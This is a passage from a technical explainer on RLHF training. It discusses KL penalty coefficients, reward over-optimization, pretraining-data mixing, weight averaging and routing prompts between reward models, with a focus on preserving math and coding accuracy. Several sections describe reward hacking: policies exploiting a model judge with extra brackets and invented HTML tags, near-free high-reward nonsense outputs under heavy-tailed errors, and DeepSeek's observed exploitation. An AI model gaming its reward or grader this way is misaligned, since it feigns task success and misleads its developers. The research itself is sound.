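Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective for one prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives a plain correct answer 80% of the time and a polished wrong one 20% of the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the correct answer if the reward model scores that answer 1 point above or 1 point below the wrong one.

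| $\beta$ | Wrong answer scores 1 point higher | Correct answer scores 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 83% |
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 5$, accuracy falls 3 points when the reward model is wrong, but rises only 3 points when it is right. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy follows the reward model almost completely in both cases. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers that the reference model can produce (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

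The best setting therefore depends on how often the reward model is right. To keep accuracy at 80% on a benchmark made up entirely of problems like this one, the reward model would have to favor the correct answer on 53% of the problems at $\beta = 5$, 64% at $\beta = 1$, 73% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 80% at $\beta = 0.1$. With almost no penalty, the policy solves exactly the problems on which the reward model is right, so accuracy falls unless the reward model is at least as accurate as the policy was before training. The same reward model can therefore help a weak policy and harm a strong one, which may partly explain why accurate starting models lost the most in some of the preference-training experiments.

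### What the penalty does not measure

KL divergence measures changes in probability, not in correctness. Suppose RLHF teaches a policy to open every answer with a greeting that the reference model used 1% of the time. That harmless change adds 4.6 to the KL divergence. Now suppose the reference model writes the right final digit 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, and RLHF makes the two equally likely. Accuracy on the problem falls from 95% to 50%, but the KL divergence rises by only 0.83. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

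The penalty also applies only to the training prompts, because the objective averages the KL term over those prompts (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A small KL divergence on chat prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a small one on math prompts.

Developers can measure the difference by sampling the policy's solutions to held-out math problems and averaging each solution's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If the average is much larger than on chat prompts, raising $\beta$ may slow the chat training with little effect on math. Adding math prompts and giving every answer the same score, as in the diagnostic rerun, would apply the penalty to math directly.

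### The over-optimization law and early stopping

Gao and colleagues' 2022 over-optimization law, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. One value of $a$ worked for all of them, while $b$ changed smoothly with size. Larger reward models gave higher true scores, which corresponds to a smaller $b$.

Small changes in $b$ move the peak a long way. With made-up constants $a = 1$ and $b = 1/3$, true quality peaks at a KL divergence of 55. If $b$ is a fifth smaller, the peak moves to 245. A KL divergence that is safe with one reward model can be far too large with another. The size of the policy mattered much less, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

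Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then repeated it with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL distance, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and true scores. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

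Later work extends the law but doesn't connect it to accuracy on math or code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

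There is evidence that a KL penalty can help beyond what early stopping achieves. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on chat preferences, with and without a KL penalty whose strength they tuned. Even with early stopping in every run, the penalty raised the win rate against reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. These are chat results, judged by the same model that supplied the preferences.

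### Catastrophic Goodhart

In theory, a KL penalty of any size is an unreliable defense against some kinds of reward error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a reward model's score as the sum of true quality and an error. They study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

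Suppose the reference model writes a certain nonsense answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores it 10,000 points too high. A policy that writes this answer once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is approximately

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} = 0.001 \times \log(10^{6}) \approx 0.014$$

where $\alpha$ is the new probability of the answer and $q$ the old one. The penalty is negligible even at $\beta = 5$. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference model.

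Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise the optimal policy's true quality without limit. However, they say that independence seems not to hold in practice. A reward model that gives confident prose higher scores, for example, makes larger errors on confident wrong answers.

Their tests of two open reward models found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scores unusually high. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama 2-chat and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, too little to justify the divergence with this reward model. Even with heavy tails, training may not find the harmful policies, because they are only one family of high-scoring policies.

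Bounded rewards prevent the problem, and common training setups already bound them. GRPO standardizes scores within each group of answers, so no advantage in a group of eight can reach 3, however extreme the score. For math and code, ordinary scoring errors are the more immediate concern. In the two-answer example, a one-point error was enough to ruin accuracy when the KL penalty was weak.

### Coefficients in published recipes

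Published KL coefficients for training with learned rewards range from zero to 0.05. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) reports a coefficient of 0.04, which is typical of the older recipes, while NVIDIA used no penalty.

| Recipe | Source of the reward | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Chat reward model | Best human ratings at 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Qwen, *Qwen Technical Report* | Reward model, with normalized scores | 0.04 |
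| Tülu 2 13B, Ivison and colleagues | 13B chat reward model | 0.05 |
| Tülu 2 13B, Ivison and colleagues | 70B chat reward model | 0.0325 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | Rule-based checks | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF stage | 72B chat reward model | 0 |

DeepSeek kept most of these settings for R1's second stage, which added preference rewards.

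The coefficients are on different scales. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, $\beta$ must also be 10 times as large to give the same optimal policy. Qwen's developers normalized the reward with a running mean, whereas Ivison and colleagues left it unscaled. The scale also depends on where the penalty is applied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. GRPO therefore weighs the coefficient against standardized advantages rather than the reward model's raw scores.

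All of these values are small. At $\beta = 0.05$, a gain of 1 point of reward offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 20. In the two-answer example, if the wrong answer's reward is 1 point higher, the optimal policy would give the correct answer about once in 120 million attempts. Accuracy doesn't fall this far in most real runs, probably because training stops well short of the optimum.

### Replacing the reference model

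Replacing the reference model with the current policy, as DeepSeek does, weakens the penalty further over a long run, because the penalty then measures distance from the new reference. Ackermann and colleagues show that if training reached the optimum every time, $i$ rounds at coefficient $\beta$ would lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta/i$. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$ and a mistaken reward model, the correct answer's probability would be 60% after one round, 35% after two and 0.02% after ten.

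A fixed reference model can stall long training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. The report's method periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. This makes sense if the reward is reliable, because the policy should then be free to keep improving. With a chat reward model, however, each replacement also makes the policy's earlier mistakes part of the new reference.

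Replacing the reference model can still help when the reward is learned. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model to measure true quality. Replacing the reference model raised the win rate of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1% and worked better than every fixed KL coefficient they tried. Three of four models improved, while the fourth slipped from 82.5% to 82.0%. Since lowering $\beta$ did not give the same result, the researchers attribute the benefit to the path that training takes. After the reward levels off in each round, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward, and the reward model is more accurate there. The experiment included no math or code.

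DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage. If it kept the first stage's schedule for replacing the reference model, it replaced that model only about once during those 400 steps.

### Why recent recipes use little or no penalty

Many recent recipes train on verifiable rewards, which give the policy fewer errors to exploit than a chat reward model does. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best KL penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This finding supports weakening the penalty when a program checks the answers, but not when a chat reward model scores them.

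*Nemotron-Cascade* is the more relevant case, because its RLHF stage used a chat reward model with no KL penalty and still improved math and coding accuracy. Other features of the recipe limited the risk of training without the penalty. The reward model was large, and its scores depended less on style than those of smaller models. Training ended after about 800 steps. NVIDIA also sampled new answers after every policy update, which it says made training more stable. In other experiments, GRPO on freshly sampled answers caused little forgetting even without a KL penalty.

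NVIDIA didn't need the penalty to protect the finished model's math and coding scores either, since later stages trained both skills on verifiable rewards. Dropping the penalty also means running one fewer model, because the reference model is only needed to measure how far the policy has moved from it. Qwen's PPO setup ran four models (the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model).

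*Scaling Up RL* disagrees with the general move away from the KL penalty. It argues that the case for removing the penalty is often based on runs that start from base models, which have to change a great deal. A model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has more useful behavior to preserve, and the penalty helped keep its training stable. Ordinary RLHF usually starts from an SFT checkpoint, so this argument applies to it better than the base-model experiments do.

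### Math accuracy with and without a penalty

Few published sweeps of $\beta$ report math or coding accuracy. Ivison and colleagues provide one for GSM8K, using PPO with their 13B and 70B reward models. As they weakened the penalty, GSM8K accuracy fell while the chat score on AlpacaEval 2 rose. The chat score was highest at the lowest coefficient, so a developer who chose $\beta$ by chat score alone would have picked a setting that lowered math accuracy.

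The best coefficient also depended on the reward model. With the 13B reward model, average performance across all benchmarks dropped sharply as the penalty weakened. The 70B one was more robust and did better at a lower coefficient, so the researchers used 0.0325 for it. They tried values between 0.01 and 0.05 in pilot runs, so the results are weak evidence about the much smaller coefficients in recent recipes. They plot the GSM8K results without giving the numbers, and show no separate curve for code.

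Ackermann and colleagues compared GSM8K accuracy with and without a tuned KL penalty under two rewards. The first was a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The second replaced the correctness check with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5.

| Policy and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
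|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5B, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 7.9 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger policy collapsed almost completely without the penalty but gained 18 points with it. Without a penalty, the policies had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The smaller policy scored 3.5 points higher with the penalty, but that difference is within the variation between its three training runs.

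These results agree with the two-answer example, in which the penalty helps when the reward is easy to exploit and can hold back learning when the reward is accurate. They don't show how large the effect would be in RLHF, because the judge was given the correct answer and a chat reward model never is. Stopping early might also have worked as well as the penalty, since accuracy without a penalty peaked early in training and then fell. A different method, which discourages large gradients instead of distance from the reference model, beat the KL penalty in all four settings and reached 67.8% where the penalty reached 55.5%.

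Other sweeps measured reward or human ratings, and their results conflict on whether a weaker penalty helps. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a weaker penalty led to higher reward and greater drift. In *SuperHF* (2023), reward was lowest without a penalty (−2.86), rose to −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2, and fell to −2.13 at 0.4. Its developers attribute the low reward at small coefficients to unstable training. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor at coefficients of both 0 and 2. None of these results shows which coefficient would best preserve math or coding accuracy. Qwen's developers found that the penalty was enough to prevent benchmark losses except on math and code.

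### Choosing a coefficient

Reward models score on different scales, so a KL coefficient from someone else's recipe is only a starting point. A developer can first put the scores on a known scale, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation on the SFT checkpoint's answers. They can then try widely spaced coefficients, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and save checkpoints often in each run.

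The KL estimate needs checking before the sweep. GRPO commonly estimates the divergence from the tokens the policy sampled. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this estimate becomes biased when the answers come from a slightly older version of the policy. Tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model can then receive very large weights, and the resulting noise can destabilize training. DeepSeek corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled.

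For every checkpoint, plot the accuracy from a checker on held-out math and coding problems against the KL divergence on those same problems. A second plot should show the chat reward, or preferably a win rate from an independent judge, against the divergence on chat prompts. The shape of the accuracy plot shows what the penalty is doing:

- If the curves for different coefficients lie on top of one another, the penalty is acting like early stopping. A run without it, stopped at the right checkpoint, would preserve accuracy equally well.
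- If accuracy at the same distance is higher with a stronger penalty, the penalty is also steering the policy toward better answers, and early stopping cannot replace it.
- If accuracy falls from the start at every coefficient, tuning $\beta$ will only slow the loss. The reward model or the training prompts need to change.

The developer should then choose the checkpoint with the best chat result among those with acceptable accuracy. Suppose the SFT checkpoint solves 60% of the problems, and the developer will accept a loss of 1 percentage point. A run at $\beta = 0.001$ ends with a chat win rate of 70% and an accuracy of 53%, while a run at $\beta = 0.01$ ends with a win rate of 66% and an accuracy of 60%. The second is the better choice, unless an earlier checkpoint from the first run matches it on both measures. The developer should set the acceptable loss before looking at the results,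 allow for the paired standard error, and measure the chosen checkpoint's accuracy again on problems that weren't used to choose it.

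## Mixing in pretraining data and averaging weights

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the original model. Two other common methods limit the damage from RLHF without changing the reward. Developers can keep training the policy on pretraining data during RLHF, or average its weights with those of the model from before RLHF. Both methods have restored lost scores on reading comprehension and translation, but there is much less evidence about math and code.

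### The PPO-ptx objective

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they added a pretraining term to the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty. In the second part, $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\log\pi(z)$ is the log-probability that the policy gives it, so maximizing this part is ordinary next-token training. The researchers call the method PPO-ptx and set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives plain PPO.

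Each update added the PPO gradient on a small batch of answers to $\gamma$ times the gradient on pretraining text. Training used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer, or about 2 million for 256,000 answers, which doubled the training time. With only four pieces per answer, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. With 32, human ratings looked better in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long.

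### What the pretraining term restored

The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored when the prompt included worked examples. QuAC is a set of questions asked in a conversation about a passage.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
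| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO lost 8 to 18 points against GPT-3 on the first four benchmarks. The pretraining term recovered the whole loss on SQuAD and QuAC, and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the SFT model had already fallen below GPT-3 and the PPO model was slightly better than the SFT model, so RLHF was probably not the cause of that loss. (The SFT column is only an approximate "before" score, because PPO started from a separate SFT checkpoint trained for fewer epochs and with 10% pretraining data.)

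Recovery was weaker without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 F1, the SFT model 15.8, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. Most of that loss was also already present in the SFT model, before RLHF. Some of the loss may be due to answer format, since F1 measures word overlap with a short reference answer and a model that replies in full sentences scores lower.

Mixing in pretraining data worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, the two datasets the researchers used for tuning. Raising $\beta$ to 2.0, 100 times the default, did not reverse them and sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the training prompts, while the pretraining term covers many other kinds of text.

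Increasing the weight $\gamma$ on the pretraining term lowered the reward on held-out prompts, although human ratings hardly changed. The term also gave less protection in longer training runs. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell slightly below GPT-3's.

Neither the losses nor the recovery is evidence about math or coding accuracy. DROP is the closest to a math test, because some of its questions require counting or adding numbers from a passage. The paper shows a few example answers for code but reports no pass rates.

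Whether the same method would protect math and coding skills depends partly on what the pretraining text contains. If 5% of the pretraining text were code, a batch of 512 answers would come with about 200 pieces of code. But predicting code on a web page is a different task from writing a function to a specification. Many current assistants also learned much of their mathematics after pretraining, from long worked solutions and verifiable rewards. Ordinary web text contains few such solutions, so mixing it in may preserve the base model's skills better than those added later.

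### The Qwen passage on math and code

The most direct published statement on the subject is a short passage in the *Qwen Technical Report*. Alibaba's team added a pretraining gradient to PPO to reduce the alignment tax. The team found that, with its reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to counter the tax on benchmarks that are not strictly about code or math, such as tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The report implies, but does not state, that code and math also needed the pretraining gradient.

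The team also advises that there must be much more pretraining data than PPO data, and that the coefficient on the pretraining gradient needs care. A very large coefficient impedes learning from the reward model, and a very small one barely reduces the tax.

The passage doesn't give the coefficient, the ratio of data, or math and coding scores with and without the pretraining gradient. The report does compare SFT and RLHF versions of the 14-billion-parameter model on 300 Chinese instructions, some of them about coding and mathematics. Annotators preferred the RLHF version, but they ranked answers by overall quality rather than accuracy.

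The Qwen team found that a KL penalty was enough to offset the loss in reading comprehension from RLHF, while Ouyang and colleagues found that it wasn't, even at 100 times the usual strength. The two studies used different reward models, base models and data, and the Qwen team limits its finding to its own reward model. A developer therefore can't assume that either result will carry over to another model, on reading comprehension or on math.

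### Adding a likelihood term to DPO

DPO has a similar remedy, with preferred answers in place of pretraining text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the combined loss as

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \lambda_2\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The second term, the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer, is the ordinary SFT loss.

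Suppose DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the log-probability of a correct solution by 2 and that of a wrong one by 12. The gap between them grows by 10, so the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the correct solution is now only about a seventh as likely as before. With both weights at 1, the likelihood term adds 2 to the loss, far more than the 0.38 drop in the DPO loss, so the total loss rises. But if a developer divides the likelihood term by the length of a 100-token solution, it adds only 0.02, and the total loss still falls.

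*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested the likelihood term on math. The method samples solutions from the model, pairs correct ones with wrong ones, trains on the pairs and repeats. Over all rounds, it raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-2-70b-chat from 55.6% to 81.6%. This gain reflects the whole method, including the likelihood term. To isolate the term's effect, the researchers compared the first round with standard DPO on the same pairs, and they concluded that the term is necessary. Without it, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them.

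Fine-tuning on only the correct solutions also worked less well. It raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because the two share most of their text. Training required both the DPO term, to separate correct solutions from wrong ones, and the likelihood term, to keep the correct ones probable.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found instead that adding the likelihood term made performance worse. Its best version of Gemma-1.1-it-7B, trained with repeated rounds of multi-turn DPO, reached 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH. The model's three epochs of SFT before DPO don't obviously explain the result, since *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* found the term especially relevant after SFT. A problem has many correct solutions, so accuracy can rise while the particular solutions in the training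 pairs become less likely.

Both experiments used math data to improve math. For chat preferences, the best evidence is still *SimPO*, where adding a supervised loss on preferred answers recovered much of the lost GSM8K accuracy but lowered chat quality. This loss also makes preferred answers more likely even when they are incorrect. The source of the answers seems to matter too, since fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think on preferred answers from another model lowered its math and coding scores.

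### Blending the weights after RLHF

Weight averaging needs no change to the training. It takes the parameters before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and after RLHF, $\theta_1$, and interpolates between them:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If a parameter was 0.40 before RLHF and 0.50 after, its value at $\alpha = 0.3$ is 0.43. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run.

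A simple approximation shows why averaging weights can work. Suppose the reward rises steeply at first along the line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ and levels off at the end, so that the blend keeps a share $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain. If the SFT checkpoint is at a minimum of the math loss, small moves away from it raise that loss only slightly, and the blend has a share $\alpha^2$ of the full increase. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum, the increase may be proportional to $\alpha$.

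| $\alpha$ | Reward gain kept | Math damage, from a minimum | Math damage, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% | 80% |

In both cases, the averaged model keeps a larger share of the gain than of the damage. Real networks may not behave this way, particularly after long training, which can move the two sets of weights too far apart for the approximation to hold.

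### Averaging against other protections

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest comparison in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was to sample 32 answers to each prompt, fine-tune the model on the highest-reward answer to each, and repeat. They also tested PPO and DPO.

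As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. The researchers compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank adaptation (which trains a small set of added parameters) and distillation from the starting model. All of these methods reduced the declines but also lowered the reward. At a given level of reward, weight averaging preserved more of the benchmark scores than nearly every alternative.

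With PPO, they compared weight averaging with KL penalties, using coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients partly reduced the losses, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. The paper shows this only in a plot. The range of coefficients was also narrow because below 0.05, PPO collapsed before reaching its best reward.

Replaying pretraining data did better than averaging weights on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest test replayed 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, which is four times the amount of preference data and about 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. (The paper gives 0.03%, which matches 400 million tokens.) Lin and colleagues suspect that such a small sample leaves out much of the data that some abilities depend on. A developer who cares mainly about math and code could choose text that supports those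 skills, but the researchers did not test that.

They tested common sense with ARC, RACE and PIQA, reading with SQuAD and DROP, and translation from French to English. None of these benchmarks covers math or programming, and neither do InstructGPT's.

Their theory gives some idea of when averaging should carry over. It treats each model as a simple classifier that relies on $n$ features, of which the two models share $n_o$. If the tasks are similar, the averaged model is as accurate as one with

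$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

features. With 20 features each and 10 in common, that is about 27. If all the features are shared, averaging adds nothing, and it also adds nothing if the tasks are unrelated. The prediction for mathematics therefore depends on how much chat and math have in common inside the network, which the theory does not settle.

Lin and colleagues expected early layers to have the most in common across tasks. When they averaged only the first third of the layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They then gave each third of the network its own $\alpha$, chosen to keep the reward high. On Zephyr-7B-β, a Mistral model that others had trained with DPO, this method raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, a difference of about one standard error.

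They recommend $\alpha = 0.2$ and report that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. This seems inconsistent with their formula, in which 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made, so some of their results may use the opposite convention. Developers would do better to test values across the whole range than to copy this one.

### Averaging during training

Newer methods do the averaging during training, and some of their tests include math and code. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), the optimizer merges each preference update with part of the change that SFT made to the base model, which steers the update toward the direction of the SFT change. The two variants, OnDARE and OnTIES, use merging rules from existing methods for combining finished models. The paper compares them with standard AdamW, a KL penalty, low-rank adaptation,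 a moving average of the weights, and merging after training. It reports higher reward and a smaller alignment tax across a broad set of benchmarks, but this overall improvement does not guarantee better results on math or code.

*WARP* (2024), from Google DeepMind, trains several policies separately, merges their weights, and moves the result partway back toward the starting model. The next round starts from this new model. The resulting Gemma model did better on math and coding benchmarks than an earlier Gemma release, but the two models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of averaging.

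Some blends may even be more accurate than both of the original models, as Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) for interpolation between models from before and after alignment. This could happen if the two models make different mistakes. But choosing $\alpha$ by benchmark score biases the result, just as choosing a checkpoint that way does, so the chosen blend needs another test on new problems.

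### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Extra cost | Evidence on math and code | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining term in PPO | Twice the training time for InstructGPT, plus access to suitable text | A remark by the Qwen team, without numbers | Some reward; human ratings of InstructGPT hardly changed |
| Likelihood term in DPO | Very little | Helped GSM8K in two papers and hurt in one math study; no code results | 12 points of chat win rate in *SimPO* |
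| Averaging after RLHF | Only the evaluation of several blends | None in Lin and colleagues' tests | Reward, usually more as $\alpha$ gets smaller |
| Averaging during training | Extra copies of the weights, and for *WARP* several training runs | Broader benchmarks, but little that isolates math or code | Depends on the merging settings |

Averaging the SFT and RLHF weights after training is a sensible first test, because it needs only the two checkpoints and a developer can discard the result if it fails. Suppose the SFT checkpoint solves 60% of held-out math problems and has a chat win rate of 50%, the RLHF model solves 54% and wins 70%, and a blend at $\alpha = 0.5$ solves 59% and wins 65%. The right comparison for the blend is an earlier checkpoint from the same RLHF run that also wins 65%. Averaging beats stopping early by 2 points of math accuracy if that checkpoint solves 57%, but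 has no advantage if it solves 59%.

If every blend of the weights with acceptable chat quality still loses too much accuracy, the developer has to train again. In a PPO run, the developer could compare general pretraining text with the same amount of text rich in math and code. If only the math and code text preserves accuracy, the benefit comes from its content and not just from the extra next-token training. For DPO, adding a likelihood term on the preferred answers is easier to try, but the developer should first check how many of those for math and coding are correct.

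## Choosing which prompts the reward model scores, and when

KL penalties, pretraining data and weight averaging limit how much RLHF can change a policy. Recent recipes rely more on limiting the use of the chat reward model. Developers don't use it to score problems that a program can check, and they use it for only part of the training.

### Keeping math out of RLHF

For RLHF in *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA used only prompts from the reward model's own training data, without those about mathematics and competitive programming.

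NVIDIA removed those subjects because later stages would check math answers against a key and run the code, and it expected the reward model to be less reliable than either check. The 2% drop on AIME 2025 in its early experiment with math prompts is weak evidence on its own, because it is less than one of the 30 problems and NVIDIA gives no other details. Ivison and colleagues saw a far larger loss when they added technical prompts to RLHF for Llama 3 8B, but GSM8K accuracy rose in all their Tülu 2 runs with such prompts.

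NVIDIA used only prompts from the reward model's training data because unfamiliar ones often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. A reward model still scores answers to prompts unlike any it was trained on, but the differences between those scores may mean little. GRPO standardizes the scores, so these differences still influence the policy.

Filtering prompts prevents only the harm from scoring math and code badly. Training on chat can still change how the policy solves problems, for better (as in NVIDIA's runs) or worse.

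The developers of Mellum 2 went further and used no reward model. A program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, and they did not want a reward model's noise to dominate the updates (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). This works only if the developer doesn't need reinforcement learning to improve open-ended conversation.

### How DeepSeek-R1 routes prompts

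DeepSeek trained on both kinds of prompt in one stage but scored them differently. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for a batch in the second reinforcement learning stage as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Each prompt is either a reasoning prompt or a general one, so only one of the first two terms applies to it. For a math, coding or logic problem, rules check the answer and its format. For a general request, a reward model scores helpfulness or safety, depending on which dataset the prompt came from. The language term is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language, and rewarding a higher share discourages the policy from mixing Chinese and English.

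DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to score reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit flaws in these models during large-scale training. Retraining a reward model to remove the flaws would also have taken more computing power.

Routing alone does not determine how much influence each reward has. Under GRPO, math prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to the reward term, while chat prompts almost always contribute. If a batch is half math and half chat, and 60% of the math prompts have all right or all wrong answers, then only 20% of the batch is math that contributes, compared with 50% chat. The reward model therefore scores about 71% of the contributing prompts. That share grows as the policy learns to answer more of the math prompts correctly every time.

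The filter from NVIDIA's math stage would help here. After each epoch, it dropped the problems that the policy had solved every time or never, then put back 10% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones. As a result, about 90% of the training samples provided a useful signal.

### Limiting how long the reward model acts

DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, to avoid the kind of reward hacking that lowered Codeforces performance in its other run.

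The table shows scores before and after the whole stage.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The finished model lost no accuracy on these math and coding benchmarks, though its AIME gain amounts to only half a problem. The scores also don't isolate the reward model's effect, because DeepSeek publishes none from the end of the first 1,300 steps, which used only reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. AIME accuracy could have reached 82% by then and fallen during the last 400 steps, or it could have risen throughout.

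The reward model probably contributed more to the chat gains than the additional reasoning training did. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning had lowered the Arena-Hard score from 77.0 to 73.2, so another 1,300 steps of similar training are unlikely to explain a 17-point rise.

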